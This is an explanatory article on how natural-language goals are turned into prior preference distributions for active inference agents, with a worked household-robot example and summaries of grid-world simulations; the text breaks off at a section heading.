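# Translating natural-language goals into prior preference distributions for active inference agents

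## What an active inference agent is told to want

In active inference, an agent perceives, plans and acts by probabilistic inference in a model of its world. The framework comes from theoretical neuroscience, where researchers use it to explain perception and choice in brains, and researchers in robotics and machine learning have since used it to build artificial agents. The designer assigns a probability to each possible observation, with higher probabilities for more desirable ones, and the agent chooses actions that it expects to make its observations match this distribution. These preferences take the place of a separate reward. For example, an agent that prefers a thermometer reading of 20 degrees will switch on the heating when the thermometer reads 15.

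People don't usually express their wishes as probability distributions. Someone leaving for work might tell a home controller, "Warm the flat before I get back, but don't run up the bill." To act on this, the controller needs a probability for each possible temperature and electricity meter reading, and perhaps a different set for each hour of the afternoon. Researchers have mostly set these probabilities themselves, for small simulated worlds they designed. Several proposals would instead use a translator, usually a language model, to turn instructions into preferences. How good a translation is depends on how the agent uses those preferences.

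### The agent's model of its world

*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of active inference with finite lists of states, observations and actions. The agent cannot directly see which state the world is in. Each state produces observations, and each action moves the world from one state to another, both with certain probabilities. The agent has a generative model, which is a probabilistic account of how these hidden states change and produce observations, and stores it as arrays that the literature labels with letters.

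*Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* uses a small maze to show what each letter represents. The subject starts in the middle and can move to a left arm, a right arm or a spot with a cue. One arm usually gives a reward, and the cue shows which one. The four places and two possible reward positions make eight hidden states, and the subject can make seven different observations.

- A, the likelihood matrix, holds the probability of each observation in each hidden state. In the maze it has seven rows and eight columns. The arm that the cue points to pays with a high probability p and disappoints with probability 1 − p.
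- B, a set of transition matrices with one for each action, holds the probability of each next state. Moving left changes where the subject is and never where the reward is, and a subject who has entered an arm stays there.
- C holds the preferences. The subject strongly prefers a reward and strongly dislikes an arm without one.
- D holds the beliefs about the starting state. The subject might know that she is in the middle, for instance, and have no idea which arm pays.

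Some models add an array for habits, as *Simulating Emotions* does. A, B and D describe the world, while C describes what someone wants from it, so an instruction that states only a goal should change only C.

Older papers wrote P(o) both for C, the preferred distribution over observations, and for the model's own forecast of them. They likened the agent to a "crooked scientist" who designs experiments to confirm what he already hopes. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues object that the preferences and the forecast are different distributions, and they treat the preferences as a target outside the generative model. Confusing the two can cause errors in translation. If a designer asks a language model what the home controller should "expect" the thermometer to show at six o'clock, the model could sensibly forecast 12 degrees because nobody has been home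 all day, even though the preferred temperature is 20.

### How a plan gets its score

A policy, in this field, is a sequence of actions that the agent scores before acting. Starting from its beliefs about the present, the agent uses B to predict the states that the policy would lead to and A to predict the observations that would follow. Write Q(s|π) for the predicted states under policy π, Q(o|π) for the predicted observations, and P(o|C) for the preferred ones. The score is the expected free energy, G, and a lower score is better. For one future time step, a common way to write it is risk plus ambiguity:

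G(π) = KL[ Q(o|π) ‖ P(o|C) ] + E[ H[ P(o|s) ] ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero when they match. Risk is therefore the gap between what the agent predicts it will observe and what it prefers to observe. H is entropy, a measure of spread, and E is an average over the agent's predictions. Ambiguity is high when a policy leads to states, such as being in a dark room, where almost any observation could occur, so the agent would learn little about which state it was in.

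The other usual form subtracts information gain and pragmatic value:

G(π) = − E[ KL[ Q(s|o,π) ‖ Q(s|π) ] ] − E[ ln P(o|C) ]

Information gain is how much the agent expects the observations to change its beliefs about the hidden state. Pragmatic value is the expected log-preference, which is the natural logarithm of each observation's preferred probability, averaged over the observations the agent predicts. In the maze, a trip to the cue brings no reward, but it has high information gain because the cue shows which arm holds the reward.

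The two forms are equal. Risk is minus the entropy of the predicted observations, minus the expected log-preference. The expected log-preference is the pragmatic value, so the rest of the score, once ambiguity is added, is ambiguity minus the entropy of the predicted observations. With its sign reversed, this is the agent's uncertainty about what it will observe, minus the uncertainty it would still have if it knew the state. That difference equals the amount by which the observation is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty about the state, which is the information gain. Champion, Bowman and colleagues give a full proof using Bayes' theorem. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, explain that the agent scores a policy of several steps by adding up the scores of the steps, and that an agent still learning its A and B also gives credit to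 policies that would improve them.

The instruction enters this calculation only through ln P(o|C), and everything else comes from the agent's model. Log-preferences and information gain are on the same scale, and the agent trades one off against the other, so the size of the numbers in C matters as well as their order. If the preferences are weak, a modest chance to learn something can outweigh the goal. If C is completely flat, pragmatic value is the same for every policy, so the agent still acts but chooses by information gain alone.

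*Deconstructing deep active inference* (Champion, Grześ and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agent with a sound C can still behave badly. Its neural-network agents had to drag squares to the bottom-left corner of an image and ellipses and hearts to the bottom-right, and all took their preferences from the same reward. Agents that scored their options by reward alone solved the task under two of the three action-selection methods tested. Agents that also counted an information term failed under all three. The agent that minimised expected free energy settled on pressing "down" almost all the time, and adding even one per cent of the information term partway through training cut the reward sharply. The researchers suspect that the cause is the definition of information gain that neural-network versions of active inference tend to use, which discourages exploration in some settings. The result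 is a problem for that definition more than for the framework, but it means that rewriting a misbehaving agent's preferences may not fix its behaviour.

### From scores to actions

The agent turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, a function that raises e to the power of each number and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

P(π) = softmax( −ζ G(π) )

The precision, ζ, sets how sharply differences in score turn into differences in the probability of choosing a policy. If an agent has two policies whose scores differ by 2, a precision of 1 makes it about 7.4 times as likely to choose the better one, a probability of 88 per cent. That probability is 73 per cent at a precision of one half and 98 per cent at a precision of 2. According to Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, high precision commits the agent to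 the policy with the lowest expected free energy, and very low precision leaves it exploring more or less at random.

Precision and strong preferences are easy to confuse because both make an agent look more determined. Precision multiplies the whole score, including information gain, while larger differences in C give the goal more weight relative to information gain. A translator that writes C controls the strength of the preferences but usually not the precision.

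Implementations differ in how the agent chooses an action at the last step. In *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), the agent selects a policy and carries out its first action. In Torresan and colleagues' implementation, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the policies that begin with each action and takes the action with the largest total. Their agent also lowers the probability of policies that fit badly with what it has observed so far. Both kinds of agent usually plan again after each new observation, so an error in C affects each new plan.

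### What kind of numbers C contains

A translator also has to match the format that the agent's software uses, and papers use the letter C for different quantities. Champion, Bowman and colleagues use it for probabilities, which must lie between zero and one and sum to one. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) uses it for log-preferences over outcomes and for costs of hidden states. A cost adds to the score, so a larger number means the state is less wanted. If a translator gave log-preferences to software built for costs, the agent would pursue what its user hoped to avoid.

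The agent scores outcomes by the logarithms of their preferred probabilities, and only the differences between these logarithms affect which policy it chooses. Halving a preferred probability lowers its logarithm by about 0.69, whether the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.01 to 0.005. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a translator that writes zero for "I'd rather not" bans the outcome absolutely. Any policy with even a slight chance of that outcome gets an infinitely bad score, and if every policy carries such a chance, the agent can't rank them.

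Most agents observe through several channels, called modalities, each with its own preference vector. The home controller would have one vector for temperature and another for electricity use, and the expected log-preferences from the two would add in the score. This keeps C small and readable, but separate vectors cannot express a preference that links two modalities. "Spend what you like if it's freezing" needs a combined channel, with an entry for each pairing of temperature and electricity use. A flat vector expresses indifference, so it is the natural default for a modality the user never mentioned.

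### Preferences over observations and over states

So far C has ranked observations, but it can rank hidden states instead, in which case the risk term compares predicted states with preferred states. The instruction "Warm the flat", for example, is about the flat's temperature, which is a hidden state, and the thermometer reading is only evidence of it. An agent with preferences over readings could satisfy them equally well by putting a lamp beside the thermometer, if its model included that option.

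Preferences over states and preferences over observations coincide when every state produces its own distinct observation. With a noisy sensor they differ. Champion, Bowman and colleagues give an example with two states and two readings, where the sensor is right 60 per cent of the time. Suppose the designer wants the first reading to appear 80 per cent of the time. No preference over states can produce that frequency, because even if the world were always in the first state, the first reading would appear only 60 per cent of the time. Solving for the state probabilities gives the impossible values 2 and −1. With this sensor, only preferred frequencies between 40 and 60 per cent correspond to any preference over states.

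The same researchers stress that this does not break ordinary agents. A designer can set preferences over either observations or states, use the matching form of expected free energy, and get a working planner. Problems arise when one system uses both, or when someone assumes that a preference written for observations will apply unchanged to states. The state-based score is also never lower than the observation-based one, and the researchers leave open whether this difference changes behaviour.

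They consider preferences over states safer, because these are always mathematically valid, and preferences over observations often more practical, because a designer can write them before a full model exists. Preferences over states are especially hard to write when the agent learns its own model from camera images. Its hidden states are whatever its neural network learned, and there may be no single number in them that stands for "warm". Mazzaglia and colleagues describe a way around this, in which the designer supplies an observation of the desired situation, such as a picture, and the agent infers the preferred state from it. They also note that a preference stated directly as an image is hard to match when the image has thousands of pixels.

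### How designers have set preferences

Setting C by hand is the oldest method, and it works well in a maze with seven observations, but it quickly gets hard beyond that. Sajid and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference: demystified and compared*, explain that preferences may change over time, and that the designer may be unable to tell different types of outcome apart or may not know the domain well enough. Mazzaglia and colleagues called the choice of preferences for artificial agents "problematic" and still unresolved for many practical applications. Three years later, Torresan and colleagues found that how to specify them had received "hardly any attention", even though every active inference agent needs its preferences specified.

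The best-known illustration comes from Champion, Grześ and colleagues, who in 2023 reviewed an earlier agent that drove a simulated car up a hill. Its designer had reserved one dimension of the hidden state for the car's position and fixed the predicted value of that dimension at the target. The reviewers objected that someone would have to rebuild the model for each new environment, and that in some environments it would be unclear how to specify the goal this way. In Pac-Man, for example, the player must eat all the dots while avoiding the ghosts, but the agent receives only an image of the screen, not the positions of Pac-Man or the ghosts, so there is no obvious place in its hidden state to put the goal.

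A translator is attractive because a person can explain Pac-Man in one short sentence. But a preference can only refer to variables in the agent's model. Even if a language model interprets "avoid the ghosts" correctly, it cannot express that as a preference until someone, or another component, supplies a variable for ghosts.

Many researchers have avoided the problem by using an existing reward. Standard test environments for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to accumulate reward, provide a numerical reward for each outcome. A designer can treat the reward as another observation and make high values the preferred ones. Alternatively, the designer can convert rewards directly, as Champion, Grześ and colleagues did, by making each observation's preferred probability proportional to the exponential of its reward times a strength factor. Nuijten, Lukashchuk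 and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, interpret preferences in general as exponentiated rewards. The method depends on how carefully the reward was designed, and Mazzaglia and colleagues warn that it works well only in well-engineered environments. A flat has no built-in reward signal, so the home controller's designer would still have to specify one.

The remaining option is for the agent to learn its preferences, either from expert demonstrations, much as inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from watching someone act well, or from its own experience. Sajid and colleagues started an agent with no preference among outcomes and let it update a count for each outcome it met. Depending on its experience, the agent could come to seek the frisbee, which was the intended prize, or the holes, which were the intended hazard. This is an interesting model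 of how a creature acquires its tastes, but an unreliable way to get an agent to do what somebody asked, because the procedure uses no information about what that person wants. Demonstrations do provide that information, but they require an expert who can perform the task, and they cannot easily convey a new request.

### The choices hidden in an instruction

A translator that starts from a sentence has four things to settle, and the sentence rarely settles them all.

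Translating a goal into prior preferences requires choosing which modalities matter. A request about a flat might mention heat and money but not humidity, or the noise of the boiler while a neighbour's child naps. An instruction is underspecified when it omits outcomes that matter to the person who gave it. A uniform preference vector over an unmentioned modality makes the agent indifferent among its outcomes, which may be right for humidity but wrong for boiler noise during the nap.

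The translation must specify which outcomes the person prefers within each modality. "Warm" could mean 19 degrees or 23, and "run up the bill" implies a comparison with a usual amount that the sentence leaves out.

Deciding how strongly the agent should prefer them is harder, because people seldom say. Torresan and colleagues treat strength as one of two free choices in any preference distribution. The designer can put nearly all the probability on one outcome or spread it over several. In the flat, the relative strength of the two vectors determines how much money a degree is worth. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) describes a simulation which suggests that stronger preferences are not always better. The researchers took an agent with competing bodily needs and raised the weight of one need in its preferences. The change helped where the agent had been struggling but reduced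 its survival where it had been coping, apparently because it overcommitted to that need. The agent also visited a narrower range of bodily states, so it learned less about the others.

The other free choice that Torresan and colleagues identify is whether C stays the same at every step of a plan or changes from step to step. "Before I get back" calls for a preference that starts weak and strengthens towards six o'clock. If the translator overlooked those words and wrote one fixed vector, the agent would have a reason to start heating at once, since each warm hour improves the score, and the owner would pay to heat an empty flat all afternoon.

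## One household instruction worked through in numbers

Standard accounts of active inference, such as *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024), assume that the agent already has preferences. A small example with invented figures shows how much depends on the earlier step, when a translator turns a sentence into numbers.

Someone tells a household robot, "Tidy the room quietly." The robot can tidy by hand or use the vacuum cleaner. Its model has two outcome modalities, the state of the room (tidy or untidy) and the noise of the job (quiet or loud). If the robot tidies by hand, it predicts a tidy room with probability 0.7 and a quiet job with probability 0.9. If it vacuums, it predicts a tidy room with probability 0.95 and a quiet job with probability 0.1. The translator writes one preference vector for each modality, giving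 0.9 to tidy and 0.1 to untidy in the first, and 0.9 to quiet and 0.1 to loud in the second.

### Scoring the two plans

If we leave information gain aside for now, a plan's score is its expected log-preference with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Nuijten and colleagues call planning by this score alone "cross-entropy planning" and show that it amounts to maximising expected reward.

Under the preference distribution, a tidy room has a surprisal of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and an untidy one has a surprisal of −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. The surprisal is also about 0.11 for quiet and 2.30 for loud.

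- Tidying by hand costs 0.7 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 2.30 = 0.76 for tidiness and 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.33 for noise, a total of 1.09.
- Vacuuming costs 0.95 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 2.30 = 0.22 for tidiness and 0.1 × 0.11 + 0.9 × 2.30 = 2.08 for noise, a total of 2.30.

Vacuuming is worse by 1.21. At precision 1, the softmax makes hand tidying about 3.3 (e^1.21) times as likely as vacuuming, so the robot tidies by hand with probability 0.77. That may be less reliable than the person expected. If the robot chose afresh every day, it would go a week without vacuuming only 16 per cent of the time, even though the translation is correct.

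### Changing one number at a time

With two outcomes in a modality, all that matters about the preference is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability given to the wanted outcome. Write L(quiet) and L(tidy) for the log-odds in the two vectors. The advantage of hand tidying, meaning the cost of vacuuming minus the cost of tidying by hand, is

0.8 × L(quiet) − 0.25 × L(tidy).

The 0.8 is the difference between the two plans' chances of being quiet, and the 0.25 is the difference between their chances of leaving the room tidy. With both preferences at 0.9, each L is ln 9, or 2.197, and the advantage is 1.21 as before.

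Suppose the translator writes 0.6 for quiet instead of 0.9. Quiet still ranks above loud, as instructed, but the gap in log preference shrinks to 0.41, compared with 2.20 between tidy and untidy. The advantage of hand tidying falls to −0.22, and the robot vacuums with probability 0.56. If the translator overlooks "quietly" and leaves the noise vector flat at 0.5, that probability is 0.63.

The two plans are equally good when quiet has a preferred probability of about 0.665. The word "quietly" doesn't specify whether that probability should be 0.6 or 0.7, yet those values lead to opposite choices. A translator could keep several readings and average over them, but one that writes a single vector has to choose a value above or below the threshold, probably without any information about where the threshold is.

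The break-even value for quiet also depends on the tidiness vector. If the translator raises tidy from 0.9 to 0.99, perhaps because the person sounded exasperated about the mess, the break-even value rises to 0.81. With a preference of 0.75 for quiet, the agent would tidy by hand before that change and vacuum after it. A translator that handles each phrase of an instruction separately can therefore write two vectors that are each sensible but together produce the wrong action.

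### Adding information gain

We now assume that the robot also counts information gain, and that it can observe exactly how tidy the room is and how loud the job was. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) explains that partial observability adds an ambiguity term to the score. Here each outcome reveals its state completely, so that term is zero and the score is risk alone. Observing the result also removes all uncertainty, so a plan's information gain equals the entropy of its predicted outcomes. We also assume that tidiness and noise vary independently, so their entropies add.

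Hand tidying has an information gain of 0.94 nats and vacuuming has 0.52. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and a fair coin toss carries 0.69 of them.) Noise is equally uncertain for both jobs, since hand tidying is quiet nine times in ten and vacuuming is loud nine times in ten, so the whole difference of 0.41 nats comes from tidiness. The robot's predictions about tidiness are fairly certain for vacuuming and much less certain for hand tidying, and this uncertainty raises hand tidying's score. This lowers the break-even value for quiet from 0.665 to about 0.54.

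| Preferred probability of quiet | Cost by hand | Cost by vacuum | Probability of tidying by hand | Same, with information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 (noise left out) | 1.46 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

With quiet at 0.6, the robot now leans towards tidying by hand, as it should, but its preferences still favour the vacuum cleaner. It leans the right way only because its uncertainty about the result adds enough information gain to outweigh those preferences. Someone who tested the translator by watching the robot would probably conclude that "quietly" had been translated correctly. The mistake could surface much later, after a change unrelated to preferences. For example, pymdp, a Python library for active inference, has a switch that turns off this kind of information gain. If a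 developer used it to simplify the planner, the robot would choose the vacuum cleaner more often than not.

Switching it off does not help in every task, though. In van Oostrum and colleagues' version of the maze, the agent uses what it learns from the cue on its next move. Nuijten and colleagues also found that planning with the information terms beat planning without them in three grid worlds. The household case is different because nothing the robot learns about its own tidying affects a later choice, yet the calculation still counts that information as a benefit. Champion and colleagues describe a closely related entropy term as keeping the agent's options open by letting it reach a wide variety of states, which in this room include an untidy one.

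Poorer sensors change the result again. If the camera misjudges tidiness one time in ten, in either direction, and the preference applies to the camera's reports, the chance of a "tidy" report is 0.66 by hand and 0.86 by vacuum. The extra information gain of hand tidying shrinks to 0.24 nats, and the break-even value for quiet is 0.56. The same preference vector can therefore be strong enough with one camera and too weak with another, so a translator needs some information about the robot's model to check whether its numbers are adequate.

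### How far an error can shift a choice

A general rule covers all these cases. Suppose the log-preferences ought to be ln P(o|C) and the translator writes ln P(o|C) + d(o), where d(o) is its error for outcome o. The error changes the score of a policy π only through its pragmatic value, by −Σ Q(o|π) d(o). The difference between the scores of two policies, 1 and 2, therefore changes by

−Σ [ Q(o|1) − Q(o|2) ] d(o).

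Both predictions sum to one, so the brackets sum to zero. Some outcomes are likelier under policy 1 and others under policy 2, and the total surplus on one side equals the total surplus on the other. That total is the total variation distance between the two predictions, written TV. It is 0 when the policies lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities and 1 when they have no possible outcome in common. The error does most damage when it takes its highest value on every outcome that policy 1 makes likelier and its lowest value on every outcome that policy 2 makes likelier, or the reverse. Hence

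|change in score difference| ≤ TV × (max d − min d).

The second factor is the range of the error. An error that adds the same amount to every log-preference has a range of zero, so van Oostrum and colleagues can give their maze agent weights of 3 for a reward, 2 for nothing and 1 for a loss without rescaling them to sum to one.

In the household example, writing 0.6 for quiet instead of 0.9 gives an error of ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.405 for quiet and ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.386 for loud. The range of these errors is 1.79 and the total variation distance for noise is 0.8, so under the rule the advantage of hand tidying can change by at most 1.43. It fell by exactly that much, from 1.21 to −0.22. The change always equals the limit when a modality has only two outcomes, but is often smaller when there are more. If an agent has separate vectors for separate modalities, or adds up the scores of several steps,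 the limits are also added together.

The rule helps show which errors deserve attention. An error in the noise vector reverses the choice once its range exceeds 1.51. For an error in the tidiness vector, the threshold is 4.83, because the two plans differ much less in how tidy they leave the room. The translator could raise the preference for a tidy room from 0.9 to 0.999 and the robot would still lean towards tidying by hand. If every available plan led to the same room temperature, the temperature vector could contain any finite numbers without affecting the choice. An error in that vector would start to matter if the robot were given a new plan that involved opening a window.

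The effect of an error also depends on where it falls on the probability scale. Lowering a preferred probability by one percentage point shifts the log-odds by 0.04 when it goes from 0.50 to 0.49, but by 2.41 when it goes from 0.011 to 0.001. The larger shift is enough to reverse the robot's choice for some outcomes. A translator that is accurate to within a percentage point can therefore still be badly wrong about rare and serious outcomes.

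### What precision does to an error

Precision multiplies the score difference, so it also multiplies the effect of an error on the log-odds of choosing one policy over another. The break-even point does not change, but behaviour on either side of it becomes more extreme. The policy function in pymdp has a default precision of 16. At that precision, still ignoring information gain, the robot practically never vacuums with quiet at 0.9 but vacuums 97 per cent of the time with quiet at 0.6. At precision 1, the same mistake moved the probability of vacuuming from 0.23 to 0.56.

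Lower precision limits the damage from a bad translation, but it also makes the agent follow a good one less reliably, as the week of tidying showed. Some agents don't draw their actions at random. By default, pymdp takes the most probable action, so even a tiny advantage for the vacuum cleaner would make the agent choose it every time.

Long plans have a similar effect. If the robot compares ten minutes of hand tidying with ten minutes of vacuuming, and its predicted outcomes and preference vectors stay the same from minute to minute, the score difference is ten times as large as for a single minute. With quiet at 0.6 and precision at 1, the probability of vacuuming rises from 0.56 to 0.90. A designer who tests a translator on short plans could therefore underestimate how much its errors matter on long ones.

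Habits can hide the problem. The agent in pymdp multiplies the expected free energy by the precision and then adds the logarithm of each policy's prior probability, so precision does not scale the prior. Suppose the robot has a habit of tidying by hand, with a prior of 0.8. At precision 1 it tidies by hand with probability 0.76, so it looks almost exactly like a correctly instructed robot even though the translator has written 0.6 for quiet. At precision 16 the habit is too weak to compensate, and the robot vacuums 90 per cent of the time.

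### "Never" written as probability zero

Suppose the person says, "Tidy the room, but never make any noise," and the translator gives quiet a probability of 1 and loud a probability of 0. Either way of tidying might be loud, so both now have an infinite penalty. A third plan, leaving the room alone, is certain to be quiet and to leave the room untidy. It was the worst of the three under the original preferences, with a penalty of 2.41, but it is now the only one with a finite penalty, so the robot does nothing. Since the person asked for tidying, they probably meant that the robot should do it with great care.

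Code usually avoids the infinity by adding a very small number before taking the logarithm, and the choice of that number affects the agent's behaviour. *Active Inference Tutorial Scripts*, by Smith, Friston and Whyte, adds e^−16 to a preference of zero, which gives the forbidden outcome a penalty of 16. *Tutorial 1*, Heins's beginner's guide to pymdp, puts an agent on a grid of nine squares and gives one square a preferred probability of 1 and the others 0. The program gives a move to the wrong square a penalty of 36.84, which corresponds to a probability of 10^−16, instead of the infinite penalty that a probability of zero would produce.

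With a penalty of 16 for loud, hand tidying has a penalty of 2.36 and leaving the room alone has a penalty of 2.30, so the robot is almost equally likely to do either. When the penalty for loud is 36.84, the penalty for hand tidying rises to 4.45, and the robot is about 8.6 times as likely to do nothing as to tidy by hand. The instruction and the preference vector are the same in both cases, so how strongly the robot treats the person's "never" depends on a choice a programmer made only to keep the program from crashing.

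A zero can also have a much milder effect. The older version of pymdp documented on the library's *Control* page takes preferences as relative log-probabilities and applies a softmax to them. If the translator supplies 1 and 0, intending probabilities, the program converts them to 0.73 for quiet and 0.27 for loud. It also converts the tidiness vector of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.69 and 0.31. The robot then chooses vacuuming over hand tidying with probability 0.35. A person who said "never" would therefore hear the vacuum cleaner more often than one who said "quietly" to a robot given the right format, which vacuumed with probability 0.23.

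Deliberately choosing a small probability is safer. With loud set to 0.001 and all three plans available, the robot tidies by hand with probability 0.70, leaves the room alone with probability 0.30 and vacuums less than one per cent of the time. Torresan and colleagues define even a "hard" goal as one that leaves the other outcomes close to zero rather than at zero. If the person wants an absolute ban on vacuuming, a designer can remove the vacuum cleaner from the list of policies. This forbids the action without forbidding every plan that carries a slight risk of noise.

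### A vase nobody mentioned

A vase sits on the shelf. Tidying by hand includes dusting around it, and the robot predicts a 0.2 probability of breaking it. The vacuum cleaner never goes near the shelf. The instruction doesn't mention the vase, so the translator leaves the vase's preference vector flat, with 0.5 for intact and 0.5 for broken. This default is easy to end up with. The quick-start example for pymdp, for instance, builds an agent with uniform preferences in every modality.

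If we ignore information gain, the vase doesn't affect the robot's choice. The flat preference vector gives intact and broken the same penalty, 0.69, so it adds the same amount to both plans, and the robot still tidies by hand with probability 0.77. If asked about the vase, which the instruction left out, the person might have given intact a preference probability of 0.999. That would have tipped the choice to the vacuum cleaner, with probability 0.54, so obeying "quietly" would no longer have been clearly right.

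Counting information gain makes things worse. The robot doesn't know whether the vase will survive the dusting, and finding out is worth 0.50 nats, so the risk to the vase raises the probability of hand tidying from 0.83 to 0.89. The risk term leads to the same result because a flat preference vector sets a target in which the vase breaks half the time, and a one-in-five chance of breakage is closer to that target than no chance at all.

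If the robot's model had no modality for the vase, neither effect would occur and the probability would stay at 0.83. In this example, a robot that cannot perceive the vase endangers it less than one that perceives it and is indifferent. But the first robot also cannot obey an instruction to protect the vase, whatever the translator writes.

A designer might start every unmentioned modality with a mild preference for leaving things as they are. Here, the preference for an intact vase would need to be about 0.92 just to cancel the robot's attraction to the uncertainty, and higher to offer any protection. Such defaults also work against tidying, because a robot that preferred every object to stay in its place would have a reason to leave the toys on the floor.

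### "Quiet if the baby is asleep"

Now the person says, "Tidy the room, and be quiet if the baby is asleep." The robot gets a third modality, a baby monitor that shows asleep or awake. Like "Spend what you like if it's freezing", this request links two modalities, so separate vectors cannot express it. To give quiet a probability of 0.9 during the nap, the robot needs a log-probability advantage of 2.20 for quiet over loud when the baby is asleep and none when the baby is awake, but a separate noise vector applies the same advantage in both cases. If that vector sets quiet at 0.9, the robot avoids the vacuum cleaner all day, and if it is flat, the robot leans towards vacuuming through the nap.

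A combined channel can express it. Van Oostrum and colleagues give their maze agent preferences over whole observations, each made up of a location, a reward and a cue. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) allows preferences over chosen subsets of the observations, which its agent needs because the right position for an object depends on the object's shape. Combining only the modalities that interact limits how many numbers are needed, since six modalities with two outcomes each take 12 numbers as separate vectors and 64 as a single table.

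For the baby, the translator could write 0.45 for quiet and asleep, 0.05 for loud and asleep, and 0.25 for each of the two combinations with the baby awake. If we again ignore information gain and assume that the robot's actions do not affect the baby, these numbers produce the behavior the person asked for. The robot tidies by hand with probability 0.77 during the nap and vacuums with probability 0.63 when the baby is awake.

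But suppose the robot's model predicts that loud noise wakes the baby, so that the monitor shows "awake" after any loud job. The combination "loud and asleep" then never occurs, and the robot compares "quiet and asleep" at 0.45 with "loud and awake" at 0.25, which is a much smaller penalty for noise. Hand tidying now scores 1.62 and vacuuming 1.54, where lower is better, so the robot vacuums with probability 0.52 while the baby is asleep. The noise wakes the baby, and the condition for keeping quiet no longer holds. The person also wanted the baby to stay asleep, but didn't think it needed saying. If the translator adds that wish by giving the two "asleep" combinations 0.72 and 0.08 and the two "awake" ones 0.10 each, the probability of tidying by hand during the nap goes back up to 0.74.

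Another solution in pymdp is to let one modality depend on several hidden factors, so that a designer can define a single observation, "noise during a nap", and give it an ordinary two-entry vector. This is simpler to read, but someone has to add the observation to A, the likelihood matrix, and a translator that can write only C cannot do that for a new kind of condition. The library also accepts a different preference vector for each step of a plan, which is enough for "be quiet until eight o'clock" but not for a condition that depends on what happens.

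The translator could instead check the monitor and write a new noise vector whenever the baby falls asleep or wakes up. The robot would then gain nothing by waking the baby, because it plans the whole job with the vector for a sleeping baby. But it would also be less able to plan around the nap. If the robot expects the baby to wake in half an hour, it should pick up the toys now and vacuum later, but it would score the later vacuuming as though the baby were still asleep.

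## Simulated agents given different versions of their goal

The household example uses made-up figures, but two simulation studies show what happens when researchers change an active inference agent's preferences. Torresan and colleagues gave agents in a nine-tile grid four versions of the same goal. Falcone (2026), in *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator*, compared several sets of preferences for a controller that adjusts a device with nine settings, operated remotely by simulated people. Both settings are small, and in both studies the researchers wrote the preferences by hand rather than having a language model choose them.

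### Four ways to ask for the same corner

Torresan and colleagues' agent starts in the top-left tile of a 3 by 3 grid and has to reach the bottom-right one. An episode lasts five steps, but the agent doesn't act on the last one, so it makes four moves. Each move can go up, down, left or right, which gives 256 policies. Reaching the corner takes all four moves, two right and two down, so only six policies succeed, one for each order of those moves.

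The agent always sees which tile it is on, so preferences over states and over observations are equivalent here. At first it doesn't know what its moves do. It learns the transition matrices, B, from experience and updates them at the end of each episode. It keeps no record of its own moves and has to infer them from the tiles it has seen. The researchers ran four kinds of agent, ten of each, for 200 episodes.

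Each kind of goal combines two choices that apply to any preference distribution, how strong it is and whether it changes between time steps. A hard goal concentrates the probability on one tile, while a soft goal here spreads it according to how many moves each tile is from the target. Goal shaping sets intermediate targets by giving each time step its own distribution.

| | Without shaping | With shaping |
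|---|---|---|
| Hard goal | Nearly all the probability on the corner, at every step | Nearly all the probability on one target tile per step, ending at the corner |
| Soft goal | More probability for tiles nearer the corner, at every step | More probability for tiles nearer that step's target |

Agents with hard, shaped goals learned fastest. From episode 8, all ten reached the corner every time. Agents with soft, shaped goals learned more slowly, and some still failed occasionally after episode 17, when the main phase of learning was over. Without shaping, agents with hard and soft goals both improved, got much worse around episode 50, and then recovered. After that, at least 60 per cent of them reached the corner in most episodes.

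Of the two unshaped kinds of agent, those with soft goals did slightly better, spending 15 per cent of the experiment on the goal tile against 14.2 per cent for those with hard goals. An agent that succeeds reaches the tile on the last of an episode's five steps, so even a perfect agent would spend only 20 per cent of the experiment there. Soft-goal agents therefore succeeded in about 75 per cent of episodes and hard-goal agents in about 71 per cent. With ten agents of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance.

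### What shaping costs

The shaped agents have an advantage in this comparison because their preferences contain a route. They settled on one of the six successful policies and kept to it. The unshaped agents had to find a route themselves and made more mistakes, but they eventually discovered all six routes and learned more about what each action does from each tile. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this extra knowledge might help them if something blocked a path, although the grid in the experiment had no obstacles.

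Intermediate targets can also leave the agent with no reason to favour a plan that reaches the destination. Suppose the shaped route runs along the top row and down the right-hand side, and someone puts a box on the middle tile of that side. One plan detours through the centre and still arrives on time, meeting the first and last targets but missing the two in between. Another follows the route to the top-right tile and gets stuck at the box, meeting the first two targets but missing the last two. If the preferences for all four targets are equally strong, the two plans have the same risk. The designer therefore has to make the preference for the destination stronger than those for the waypoints.

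In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, reweighting the preferences of an agent with competing bodily needs had a similar drawback. It cut the share of bodily levels the agent visited by 7 to 12 percentage points, though the agent's model of the levels it did visit became slightly more accurate. Preferences play no part in that agent's learning rule, so the change came entirely from where the agent went. The narrowing appeared again on 72 further layouts of the task. On the first eleven layouts, reweighting had also reduced survival in easier conditions, but this did not recur on the new layouts, where reweighting helped most when the task was easiest.

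### Why an untried failure can score well

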